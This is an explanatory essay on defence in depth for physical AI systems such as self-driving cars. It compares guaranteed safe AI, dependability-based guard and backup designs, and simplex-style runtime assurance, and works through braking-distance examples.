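# Defence in depth for AI systems: monitors, runtime checks and backup systems for when a world model is wrong

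## World models, how they go wrong, and the layers around them

Defence in depth means putting several layers of protection around a hazardous system, so that people are still protected when one layer fails. Nuclear engineers developed it between the 1940s and the 1960s. Safety engineers now propose it for AI systems that act in the physical world, such as self-driving cars and robots. These systems compute their actions from an internal model of their surroundings. A proof or forecast that an action is safe is only as reliable as that model, so the layers are meant to protect people when the model is wrong.

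### The model and its two parts

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes a world model as an internal representation that a system uses to interpret its environment and anticipate how it may change. The idea is broader than recent AI research on "world models". *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that any system that interacts with the world needs a predictive model of the relevant part of it. For a simple controller, the model is a set of differential equations that engineers use during design, and the finished device contains only the control rules derived from them. A self-driving car has to build most of its model as it drives.

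*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) divides the world model into a local model and a domain model. The local model covers what is present now: the road layout, the signs, the other road users and what they seem about to do. The domain model covers how these things behave, including braking, tyre friction and human reaction time.

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and a brown object is lying in its lane 60 metres ahead. The object and its position belong to the local model. The domain model holds the car's braking rate, say 8 metres per second squared on a dry road. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, so the car needs 25 metres and would stop 35 metres short of the object. Every step of that calculation can go wrong in more than one way.

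### Three kinds of error

The car may misidentify what is ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car that classifies an object in its path as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. If the object is a concrete block, the domain model may be flawless and its prediction about boxes correct, but that prediction doesn't apply. Such errors are hard to rule out because the car's perception software learned from examples, and nobody can guarantee how it will treat a new one. Researchers have changed the output of image classifiers by altering images too slightly for a person to see, and small stickers on real traffic signs have had the same effect.

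Or the car may see the block correctly but mispredict how things behave. If there is ice on the road and the true braking rate is 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to stop. It has 60, so it hits the block at about 45 km/h. Zou uses visibility to explain one way learned models can make this kind of error. A model may have learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but not how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse.

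The third error is that the car operates outside the range of conditions it was built and tested for. Engineers call this range the operational design domain, and it covers particular roads, speeds and weather. If a car designed for clear weather drives into thick fog, its local model and domain model may still be accurate, but only by luck, since the evidence for trusting them came from clear days. The car therefore has to keep checking, while in use, whether the conditions behind its approval still hold. This check is circular because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, it relies on the car's own perception, so it needs assurance too.

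Machine-learning researchers call an input "out-of-distribution" when it is unlike the data on which a component trained. Such an input can still fall inside the system's operational design domain. For example, an overturned lorry on a sunny motorway is within the domain of a car designed to drive itself on motorways, but may be unlike anything in its training data.

The three errors overlap. Fog, for example, causes misreadings, and ice is a domain-model error in a car approved for winter roads but a departure from the operational design domain in a car that is not. The division is still useful because the errors show up in different ways. A second sensor may give a different reading of the box, and a visibility reading can reveal the fog, but the ice may not show up until the car brakes.

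### Why testing before release does not settle it

Testing a system until the errors stop does little to show that it won't fail later. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another *n* clean hours at about 50–50. A short calculation gives the same figure. If we assume at the outset that every constant failure rate is equally credible, the chance of *m* more clean hours after the first *n* is *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is one half when *m* equals *n*.

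Commercial aircraft have to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion flying hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running day and night, it would take more than a century.

Cars look more hopeful if they only have to be ten times safer than human drivers. American roads see a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so at an average of 30 mph the target is roughly one death in 33 million hours. A thousand cars driving nonstop could cover that in about four years. But Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept a tenfold improvement. Germany now has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and they cite Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 from driverless cars would be a disaster. If the target is 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers,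 the same thousand cars would need 38 or 380 years. A much larger fleet would get there sooner, but a fleet of that size would already be in service, so its passengers would be part of the test.

The arithmetic also overstates what testing can show, because it assumes that the future will resemble the tests. Testers have to draw their cases at random from real conditions of use, and a software update or a change in the environment can invalidate the result. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that hard cases do not become rarer as testers collect more of them. They cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her for several yards. They ask whether any test set would have included that.

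Aircraft win approval because their engineers understand the design. If engineering evidence makes them 95% confident that a system contains no faults, *n* hours of operation without failure can support a forecast of about 10*n* more. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can't have that prior confidence in a neural network with millions or billions of learned weights. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" would replace that confidence with a proof, but the proof would be about a world model and would inherit the model's errors.

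UN News (2026) reports that rules adopted by a United Nations forum in June 2026 require manufacturers to show safety through simulation, track tests and road trials before release, then monitor and report on performance continuously once the cars are in use. One of the two regulations went to governments in draft in July, and according to the United Nations (2026) it counts as adopted unless they object within six months. Fleet reporting should help correct a bad model over months, but it cannot help a car that is already 60 metres from a concrete block, which needs protection on board.

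### Where defence in depth comes from

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the phrase to the deep trench systems of the First World War. The wartime engineers who ran the first plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, spoke of "lines of defense". These included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a backup to the backup shutdown system, a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor. A 1957 government study, quoted by the NRC (2016), argued that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence also failed. The exact phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958, and in 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors.

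Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that usage of the term has drifted since then. Its core meaning, though, is fairly stable. The NRC's glossary entry *Defense-in-depth* describes independent and redundant layers that compensate for human and mechanical failures, so that nobody relies exclusively on any one layer, however robust.

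*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the fullest statement of the approach. It sets out five levels: prevent abnormal operation, control it when it happens, control accidents that the designers foresaw, manage severe accidents that they did not foresee, and protect the public from any release of radiation. Prevention comes first because a plant's performance generally deteriorates once it departs from familiar conditions, and measures taken there are less predictable. The same reasoning applies equally well to world models. The advisory group also warns that having several levels does not justify running the plant with one of them missing.

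### Control, limitation, shutdown

The five levels include three successive automatic systems, which Bloomfield and Rushby carry over to AI. The operational control system runs the plant from day to day, keeping it efficient and, normally, safe. When a quantity such as reactor power or coolant pressure drifts too far, the limitation system brings it back while the plant keeps running. The shutdown system stops the nuclear reaction when a measurement crosses a safety limit.

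A real design shows how unequal the rungs are. For the British version of the EPR, a large water-cooled reactor, EDF's *General architecture of the Instrumentation and Control systems* (2012) claims a failure probability of 1 in 10 for the operational system, 1 in 100 for the system with the limitation functions, and 1 in 10,000 for the protection system that trips the reactor. (The figures are per demand or per year, depending on the system.)

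The control and limitation systems can be much weaker than the shutdown system because the safety argument doesn't rely on them. Suppose that dangerous disturbances arise once a year and that these systems miss every one. If the shutdown system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, accidents still happen only once in 10,000 years on average. The control and limitation systems therefore don't need strong assurance, but they must not be able to interfere with shutdown. Under an IAEA guide to reactor instrumentation, designers should isolate safety systems so that no lesser system can prevent a safety action. Strong assurance is also feasible only for small, simple systems, and a shutdown system can be small and simple because its job is narrow.

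The upper layers still matter because the argument depends on there being only one disturbance a year. If a poor primary system, meaning the capable controller that normally does the work, provoked a dangerous disturbance every day, the same shutdown system would let through an accident about every 27 years. Emergency shutdowns are also disruptive and expensive, and a limitation system that catches 99 disturbances in 100 makes them rare. The failure probabilities of the two systems can be multiplied together only if the systems fail independently, and a common-cause failure (one fault that disables several layers) would invalidate that calculation.

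In the EPR, the limitation and protection systems run on the same computer platform and both act on the control rods. EDF concedes that one shared failure could therefore prevent the rods from being inserted when needed. A second safety system on a different platform covers that case, and a third, which uses no computers, covers the loss of both platforms. Saying that "only the last rung needs strong assurance" is a simplification, because in this reactor the last rung is a small group of deliberately different systems.

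In Bloomfield and Rushby's driving example, the car also has three layers. The primary system classifies the object as a cardboard box and continues driving. A separate safety system, which also uses machine learning but builds a simpler model, detects only an unidentified obstruction and changes lanes early as a precaution. If both fail, a conventionally engineered emergency braking system stops the car hard.

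The analogy is weakest at the lowest layer, where a car's protection is, for now, much weaker than a reactor's. A reactor's protection system reads temperatures and pressures from instruments, whereas an emergency brake has to detect the obstacle, and without machine learning it can do so only crudely. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a brake does not provide full assurance. They report that when the American Automobile Association tested emergency brakes now on sale, the brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions.

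### What the layers do, and why "off" is not always safe

In any machine, the layers do four jobs in a fixed order. First, a runtime monitor must detect that the model no longer fits. A component called a guard must then block the dangerous action, such as driving on over the supposed box. Next, a backup system, simpler than the primary, must take over. If all of that comes too late, the last job is to limit the damage. On the icy road, the brakes cannot prevent the collision, but they cut the speed at impact from 72 km/h to about 45 km/h.

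The backup takes over to bring the system to a safe state, where it can remain without causing harm. This is usually simple for a train, since a failed train can stop. It is harder for a reactor, because the fuel needs cooling after the reaction stops, and a complete shutdown can require expert operators as well as automatic systems, as at Fukushima.

A moving car cannot safely be switched off. Cutting the software at 72 km/h leaves a vehicle weighing a tonne or more with nothing steering it, and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Even a car that has stopped without hitting anything may be in the wrong place. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews. The usual safe state for a car is parked off the road, but with a pedestrian under the Cruise taxi, the safe state was to stay where it was. UN rule-makers now use more modest wording.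 GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, records a May 2026 drafting change that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

So a backup system needs time and some information about the world, if only to choose where to stop. On the dry road, the car can brake as late as 25 metres from the block and still stop short of it. Until then it is in a recoverable state, meaning the backup can still bring it to a safe state. On ice, the last recoverable point was 100 metres from the block, and the car passed it before this example began. A backup that uses the dry-road braking distance would put that point at 25 metres, 75 metres too late.

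## Proposed designs for monitors, guards and backups

Two proposals describe in detail how to arrange monitors, guards and backups around a world model that may be wrong. The first relies mainly on a mathematical proof about the model, with a monitor and a backup in case the model fails. The second assumes that learned components can fail at any time, and relies mainly on a backup simple enough for engineers to vouch for. A car built to either design might contain much the same parts, but the proposals differ on which part should be the main basis for arguing that the car is safe.

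### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether, according to the model, the AI meets the specification, and produces a proof, or a bound on the chance of failure, that other people can inspect.

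For the car approaching the concrete block, the world model would contain the road, the object and the braking rate. The specification might require the chance of a collision on each trip to stay below a set figure. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public decide that figure by deliberation. The verifier would check each plan against the world model and the specification before the car acted on it.

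The AI that produces the plans does not have to be trustworthy or even intelligible, as Steve Omohundro, one of the co-authors, explains in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The AI must supply a proof with each plan, and a "gatekeeper" lets the plan through only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof may take enormous computation, but checking one is simple and takes little computation.

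This makes more depend on the world model. The model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the sensors will report. It returns a set because nobody can justify a single distribution in some cases. The car's designers may know that its braking rate will lie between 2 and 8 metres per second squared without knowing how likely each value is. The verifier has to show that the plan is acceptable for every value in the range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, so that the model allows for a whole class of things a pedestrian might do and the plan has to be safe for all of them.

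A sound overapproximation is a model that allows for everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If a plan is safe in such a model, it is safe in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues want models of this kind wherever feasible. They rank world models on a scale from no model, through trained black-box simulators and models audited by human experts, to models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law. The top level requires safety in every possible world instead of using a model.

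Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for systems that deal with human users or the world economy, and they expect those models to be learned by machine. They acknowledge that learned models are prone to being confidently wrong in new situations. Bayesian methods, which consider many candidate models and weight each by the evidence, would solve this in theory, but the exact calculation is usually too large to carry out.

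### The deployment layer and its arithmetic

The proposal therefore adds a deployment layer, in which a monitor checks for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If the monitor finds any, it disables the AI, and a trustworthy backup brings the system to a safe state. Suppose the car slows for a bend half a kilometre before the block and its wheels slip. The measured deceleration differs from the model's prediction, so the backup can take over while the road ahead is still clear.

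In the paper's driving example, the monitor checks whether the car is still within its operational design domain and, if it can, calls on the backup before the assumptions fail. The backup follows fewer rules than the primary system and has its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

The operator can also approve the AI for a limited time. When the time runs out, the AI has to pass verification again or the system goes into a safe mode. Shorter periods are easier to verify. Ammann points to black-box simplex, a design in which the verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead to show that the backup could still recover.

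Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that a controller meets its specification, and this bound falls as the controller runs for longer. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the controller will meet its specification for *n* steps if the model is right. The controller should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, the bound is about 37%. A car that makes ten decisions a second reaches 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

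The true chance of a safe run may be much higher, since many model errors do no harm. But the formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that none has happened so far*. If we know only that each step has an overall error chance of 0.001, the errors could be spread so that exactly one falls in every run of 1,000 steps, which would make the guaranteed minimum chance of a safe run zero.

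Cutting the run to 10 steps raises the bound to 99%, but a hundred such runs in a row lower it to 37% again. The time limit therefore helps only if each renewal uses new information, such as whether events on the road have matched the model's predictions.

A monitor and backup can do more. Suppose that together they safely handle 99 in 100 model errors. The model fails at some point in at most 63% of runs, so at most about 0.6% of runs end badly. But with a model this poor, the backup might pull the car over in more than half of all 100-second drives, which would make the car fairly safe but nearly useless. The figure of 99 in 100 is also an assumption, and a proof about the primary system doesn't support it.

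### Placing no trust in learned parts

Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They class it as fault avoidance, which means keeping faults out of a system, and they consider this infeasible for learned components at present. They take a "dependability" view instead, accepting that these components will fail and trying to stop the failures from doing harm. In the pure form of this view, the safety argument does not rely on the learned components. Engineers used similar methods when they had to put off-the-shelf software of uncertain pedigree into critical systems.

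The safety argument then depends on "assured" components, which there is good reason to believe will fail dangerously only very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands. Assurance is achievable if a guard can do its job without machine learning. For example, if a drone flown by an AI is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace, conventional navigation and guidance systems can locate it and turn it back at the boundary, however badly the AI flies. Sometimes designers can change the task to make this possible. A driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track doesn't need the sophisticated perception required to share a road with pedestrians.

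On an ordinary road, the guard needs information about what is around the car, which it can get most easily from the primary system's own local model. Bloomfield and Rushby list several proposed safety functions that use the primary system's model this way, including REDriver, which checks a self-driving car's planned path against Chinese traffic law.

If the perception software misses a pedestrian, she is absent from the local model. The guard then correctly calculates that the car can stop before the nearest obstacle in the model, and it lets the car drive on. The car would hit her even if engineers had proved the guard's code correct. This kind of guard can catch a bad decision, such as pulling into a gap that is too short, but not a mistake about what is around the car.

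### Eight arrangements

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs. In each, learned perception software builds a local model, and learned planning software uses it to choose actions.

1. There is no guard. Safety depends entirely on the learned software, and on the dependability view nobody can vouch for it.
2. An assured backup with conventional sensing of its own can override the controls. This suits the drone. On a road, the backup can form only a crude picture of its surroundings, so its designers have to show that it covers enough hazards and that people will accept its interventions.
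3. A conventional guard checks each action, using the primary system's local model, and there is no backup. The guard catches planning errors but inherits perception errors, so engineers can verify the guard's calculations without being able to assure the car.
4. The car has both the action guard and the assured backup. The backup supplies the assurance, and the guard reduces the number of times it has to act.
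5. The action guard has its own learned perception and its own local model, without a backup. It may detect a pedestrian whom the primary system has missed. But neither model is assured, and unless something compares the two, Bloomfield and Rushby see no gain in assurance over a shared model.
6. Two different perception systems contribute to a single local model, which the planner and the guard both use. The difference between the systems gives engineers some reason to trust the combined model, so the car is weakly assured.
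7. An assured backup joins the combined model and its guard. The backup carries the safety argument, and engineers now have some grounds for saying that it will seldom have to act.
8. Several assured backups replace the single one, each for particular driving conditions, and an assured detector chooses between them. In traffic, the backup might be a forward-looking radar that triggers emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras to look further ahead, process the images without AI, and control the car's speed.

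This ranking reflects what engineers can justify, not how often the cars would crash. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some designs may generally behave well even though nobody can assure them, and they expect giving the guard its own perception to improve safety. But two models will sometimes disagree, and a car that brakes whenever either model contains an obstacle will brake for some obstacles that aren't there.

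They prefer an assured backup with a diverse middle layer because a backup alone is too crude. An emergency brake acts late and hard, and braking is the wrong response to some hazards. They cite US data that sort 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and forward collisions are only some of them. A middle layer with learned perception can act earlier and more gently. It might keep a wide safety margin around every unidentified object, or veto a fast route that could be icy. As with a reactor's limitation system, modest confidence in this layer is enough, because it only has to keep the backup's interventions rare.

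Designers still have to plan the layers together. For example, the primary system may correctly calculate that a tight manoeuvre is safe, but have to choose a worse one because the tight one would trigger the emergency brake.

Merging two perception systems can also introduce errors, as it did in the 2018 Uber crash. Bloomfield and Rushby propose merging them by prediction, which they say is probably how human perception works. The car uses its local model to predict what the sensors will report next, then adjusts the model to reduce the error. A large error triggers slower reasoning. If a vehicle the car has been tracking suddenly disappears, this reasoning might infer that something undetected is hiding it, such as a white lorry against clouds. The car could then add the lorry to the local model and change lanes as a precaution. This design resembles the monitor in guaranteed safe AI, because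 both treat a gap between prediction and observation as evidence against the model.

Another set of checks gives earlier warning by detecting breaches of a safety margin, even when no collision follows. For example, a car might be required to keep one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer than that, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet often does, the design or its safety case is probably deficient.

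The weak point in this scheme is the domain model. The eight arrangements differ mainly in how they handle perception, and so in how they guard against errors in the local model. A radar-triggered brake that assumes a dry road would still act too late on ice. The detector that chooses between backups would help if it could recognise ice in time. Otherwise the backup has to assume poor braking everywhere, and so intervene much earlier and more often.

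### The case for trusting learned parts

Other researchers try to make the learned components themselves trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby, who disagree with this approach, call it the "trustworthiness" view. Its supporters use methods such as careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination, and count the results towards the safety argument.

The case for this view is strong on an ordinary road. A guard needs learned perception to act early and gently, so engineers must either justify some trust in that perception or settle for abrupt emergency braking. They could adapt their usual methods by writing down what the perception software must achieve, identifying the hazards, collecting training data that cover them all, and training the software with well-regarded tools. Several research groups propose much the same for whole driving systems.

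In its favour, researchers have verified some aspects of perception, notably the detection of traffic lanes, and there is evidence that combinations of perception systems are more reliable than the individual systems. But methods that guarantee robustness, meaning that a small change in the input won't change the output, have so far worked only on fairly simple systems and not on a self-driving car's object detector. A robust detector can also be wrong, for example if it reports a concrete object as a cardboard box from every angle and in every light.

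Bloomfield and Rushby regard the opposing view's methods as good practice. They describe a spectrum between the two views, where a design's position depends on how much its safety argument relies on learned parts. The argument for their own middle layer relies on them to some extent. Guaranteed safe AI is harder to place because its safety argument doesn't rely on the AI that proposes the plans, but may rely on a learned world model. In that case, someone has to justify trusting the model before the proof is useful.

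### Would a real guarantee make monitoring pointless?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop at which Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper and was offered co-authorship, but he does not believe the paper's core claims. Ammann wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) partly in response to his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He replied in a comment that he favours planning for runtime monitoring, but that such planning would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who thinks the guarantee is real, since they would not expect the system to fail.

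Ammann's post already contained most of an answer. She accepts that the guarantees apply to a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. She quotes another critic, Andrew Dickson, on NASA's Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the craft would land.

So the guarantee is conditional. A proof might establish that if the brakes deliver at least 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second will stop within 25 metres. On ice the proof is still valid, but its condition is false, and the car hits the block. The monitor checks the condition. The guarantee may also be weaker than a yes-or-no proof, such as a proved limit on a probability (at most a 1% chance that a component overheats, for example) or only an estimate that would settle on a correct limit given enough computation.

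Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore does not refute the proposal as Dalrymple and colleagues define it. Their own bound falls to 37% in the example above, which is reason enough to want a monitor. The objection is a fair criticism of the name, because most people would take "guaranteed safe" to be a promise about the car, when it is a statement about a model of the car. One commenter who works on the approach similarly argues that "guaranteed" is a misnomer if the approach supplies only some layers of protection, each with holes.

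Ammann's other answer is sound overapproximation, which means using a model that allows for everything that might happen. Such a model can be correct without being exact, for instance by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50. This leaves less for a monitor to catch. Hatfield-Dodds finds it "risible" to claim that anyone can build such models and still have them be useful.

Ammann is right about braking. The car's designers can assume a deceleration of at least 2 metres per second squared instead of 8, which covers the icy road in the example. If the car can detect obstacles 60 metres ahead, it has to stay below about 56 km/h, even on dry roads. That is a real drawback, but the car is still useful.

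Pedestrians are much harder to handle. Suppose the model assumes that anyone near the road could run onto it at 5 metres per second, and the specification requires the car to be stationary before they could reach its lane. At 72 km/h on a dry road, the car takes 2.5 seconds to stop, while a person could cover 12.5 metres. To pass someone standing 2 metres from its lane, the car would have to slow to about 12 km/h. If the model ruled out sudden dashes, the car could go faster, but the model would no longer be sound and the monitor would have to watch for them.

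Ammann's example from biology has a similar drawback. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. The check avoids simulating a whole body, but she notes that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

She accepts that the approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and that it isn't promising for chatbots. Where a sound model can't be built, she too falls back on monitoring. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has certified how inaccurate this simplification can be, but Ammann suggests that a monitor could detect a deviation and switch to a backup.

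These concessions support another of Hatfield-Dodds's complaints. He says advocates are thinking of closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but of near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together be important, especially if they protect critical infrastructure from attack.

The two camps are closest when they restrict the system until a small, reliable model is enough, instead of modelling the full problem. Omohundro would have a DNA synthesis machine make only sequences on a biosafety board's approved list, so the gatekeeper would not need to predict which sequences are dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby's shuttle bus, which runs on an isolated track, follows the same principle.

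Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and a British government agency was already funding projects that would test the approach.

### A funder changes course

That agency was ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple launched the programme and Ammann now directs it. According to its original thesis, published in early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

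AI then advanced faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had come to expect that no team would win funding in the second phase of the machine-learning strand, because frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA stopped the selection and moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

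It also dropped a planned call for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. Existing projects will run to completion. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, £22 million is going instead to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's second thesis, Ammann explains that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software and hardware.

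The 2024 design has a smaller role in the new thesis, which mentions a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup, with a certificate for their combined behaviour, as one form that later applications might take. The thesis also keeps monitoring as defence in depth, but in the strand on how people and AI work together, where the monitor's task is to flag anomalies. That may suit an engineer reviewing a power-grid plan, but a car 60 metres from a block needs the automatic handover.

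Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, partly because the world model is easier to get right. People designed the machine a program runs on and can describe precisely how it should behave, whereas nobody has a comparable description of icy roads or pedestrians. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The plan in the thesis is to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the programme ends in late 2027. The first full demonstration of a certified monitor and backup around a learned model of the physical world may have to come from elsewhere.

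## What proofs show about switching to a backup

Engineers have proved many theorems about handing control to a backup. Like the guarantees in the previous section, these theorems hold only if the machine and its surroundings behave as a model predicts. The methods differ in how much of the model has to be correct. A car on a wet road is a useful test case because its model can be correct except for one number, the braking rate.

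### The simplex architecture

Most of this work builds on the simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its traditional form. The primary system is designed for performance, such as speed or low fuel use, and nobody has to verify it. The backup, which engineers certify in advance, can keep the machine within a safe region. A decision module, also certified, serves as both runtime monitor and guard. It reads the machine's state at regular intervals and hands control to the backup if the machine could otherwise leave the safe region before the next check.

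The safe region has to leave out some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The decision module therefore uses the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

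A car heading straight for an obstacle at speed *v*, with braking rate *b*, is recoverable as long as the obstacle is no closer than the car's stopping distance, *v*²/(2*b*). Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate as the distance to the obstacle, so a car that starts in the recoverable set stays in it until it stops.

The decision module must switch to the backup before the system leaves the set. The car in the earlier example is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the module has to switch at the first check with less than 27 metres left.

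That figure assumes that the primary system holds a steady speed until the next check, which unverified software may not do. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, has a theorem that doesn't need this assumption. Its decision module switches to the backup if any command the primary system could issue might take the machine out of the safe region within two checking periods. If the module leaves the primary system in control, the machine is therefore safe at least until the next check. If the module switches, the previous check still guarantees one more period of safety, which gives the backup time to act. The module returns control to the primary system only once the machine is well inside the safe region. If the car could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, this rule would move the switch from 27 metres to about 31.

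Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared, so the car needs 50 metres to stop. The decision module still assumes 8, so it lets the primary system drive on until the car is about 27 metres from the obstacle. The backup then brakes as hard as it can, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 50 km/h. The decision module and the backup both behaved as their designers had proved they would, but the car had left the true recoverable set 50 metres from the obstacle, well before the switch.

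If the designer assumes braking of 4 metres per second squared from the start, the car switches to its backup at 52 metres and stops in time on either road. On a dry road, it switches at almost twice the distance it needs to.

### When the backup starts late

The theorem also assumes that the backup runs on time. *SOTER* reports a 104-hour simulation in which a surveillance drone flew about 1,500 kilometres between random points. Backups took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, and the primary controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer had not run the backup soon enough. If the two counts do not overlap, the backup ran too late in 34 of 143 emergencies, or about a quarter.

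The simulation used ordinary operating-system timers. The developers believe that a real-time operating system, which runs tasks to strict deadlines, would prevent such crashes. That is plausible, but the safety argument would then also depend on the operating system.

The same project shows how much a backup slows the drone. On one course, the drone took 10 seconds with the primary controller alone, but this could cause collisions. It took 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 seconds when switching between the two.

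### Safety filters and several backups

Simplex is a type of safety filter. A safety filter takes the machine's state and the primary system's command, and outputs a safe command that is as close as possible to the original. Simplex either passes the command on or replaces it with the backup's. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that adjust the command gradually.

A gradual filter could use the car's margin, which is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. The filter might let the margin shrink each second by no more than its current size. At 45 metres the margin is 20 metres, and a car at a steady 20 metres per second uses it up at exactly the permitted rate, so the filter only prevents acceleration. If the car stayed at that speed, the filter would require half braking at 35 metres and full braking at 25 metres. Braking this way is more comfortable than an emergency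 stop, but on the wet road it still starts too late, because the filter uses the same wrong braking rate and the car needed to start braking at 50 metres.

Engineers disagree about which kind of filter is more prone to chattering, or rapid changes in the output. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with designs that switch. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list it as a drawback of filters that optimise the command. They object that simplex gives the primary system only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the backup. They therefore use several backups and construct the safe region during operation to suit the conditions. Their design kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults and when the primary controller had learned by imitation.

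The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers unmanned aircraft with several backup systems. In the pattern Hobbs and colleagues describe, a switch chooses between the primary system and several recovery functions. One might avoid the ground, another might avoid other aircraft, and a third might avoid no-fly zones. When two alarms go off at once, some designs deal with the most urgent hazard first, so an aircraft that climbs to avoid the ground may enter a no-fly zone. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

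Different parts of one machine may also have to switch to their backups together. Phan and colleagues studied a ground rover that must never run out of power. When its battery runs low, the mission planner's backup sends it back to the last power station it visited. This works only if the journey back uses no more energy than the journey out. The navigation system's backup guarantees this, but its primary controller does not, so when the planner switches to its backup, navigation has to switch too. They prove that the coordinated rover never runs out of power, assuming that computing time is negligible. The *SOTER* crashes suggest that this assumption is risky.

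All these designs can also keep a machine safe without letting it finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that driving filters mostly check for collisions, road boundaries and an available fallback, but don't check whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

### Black-box simplex

Traditional simplex requires engineers to verify the backup and work out the recoverable set in advance. This takes one line of algebra for a car on a straight road, but may be impossible in practice for a group of fighter aircraft. The alternative is to simulate the backup from the current state during operation and check whether it reaches a condition known to be safe, such as standing still.

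Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use this approach to do without a verified backup altogether. Their backup can be a neural network, and it can be wrong. At each step, the system does the following:

1. The primary system proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a plan that begins with this command and then takes the machine to safety. The machine must be able to repeat the plan's last command forever without harm.
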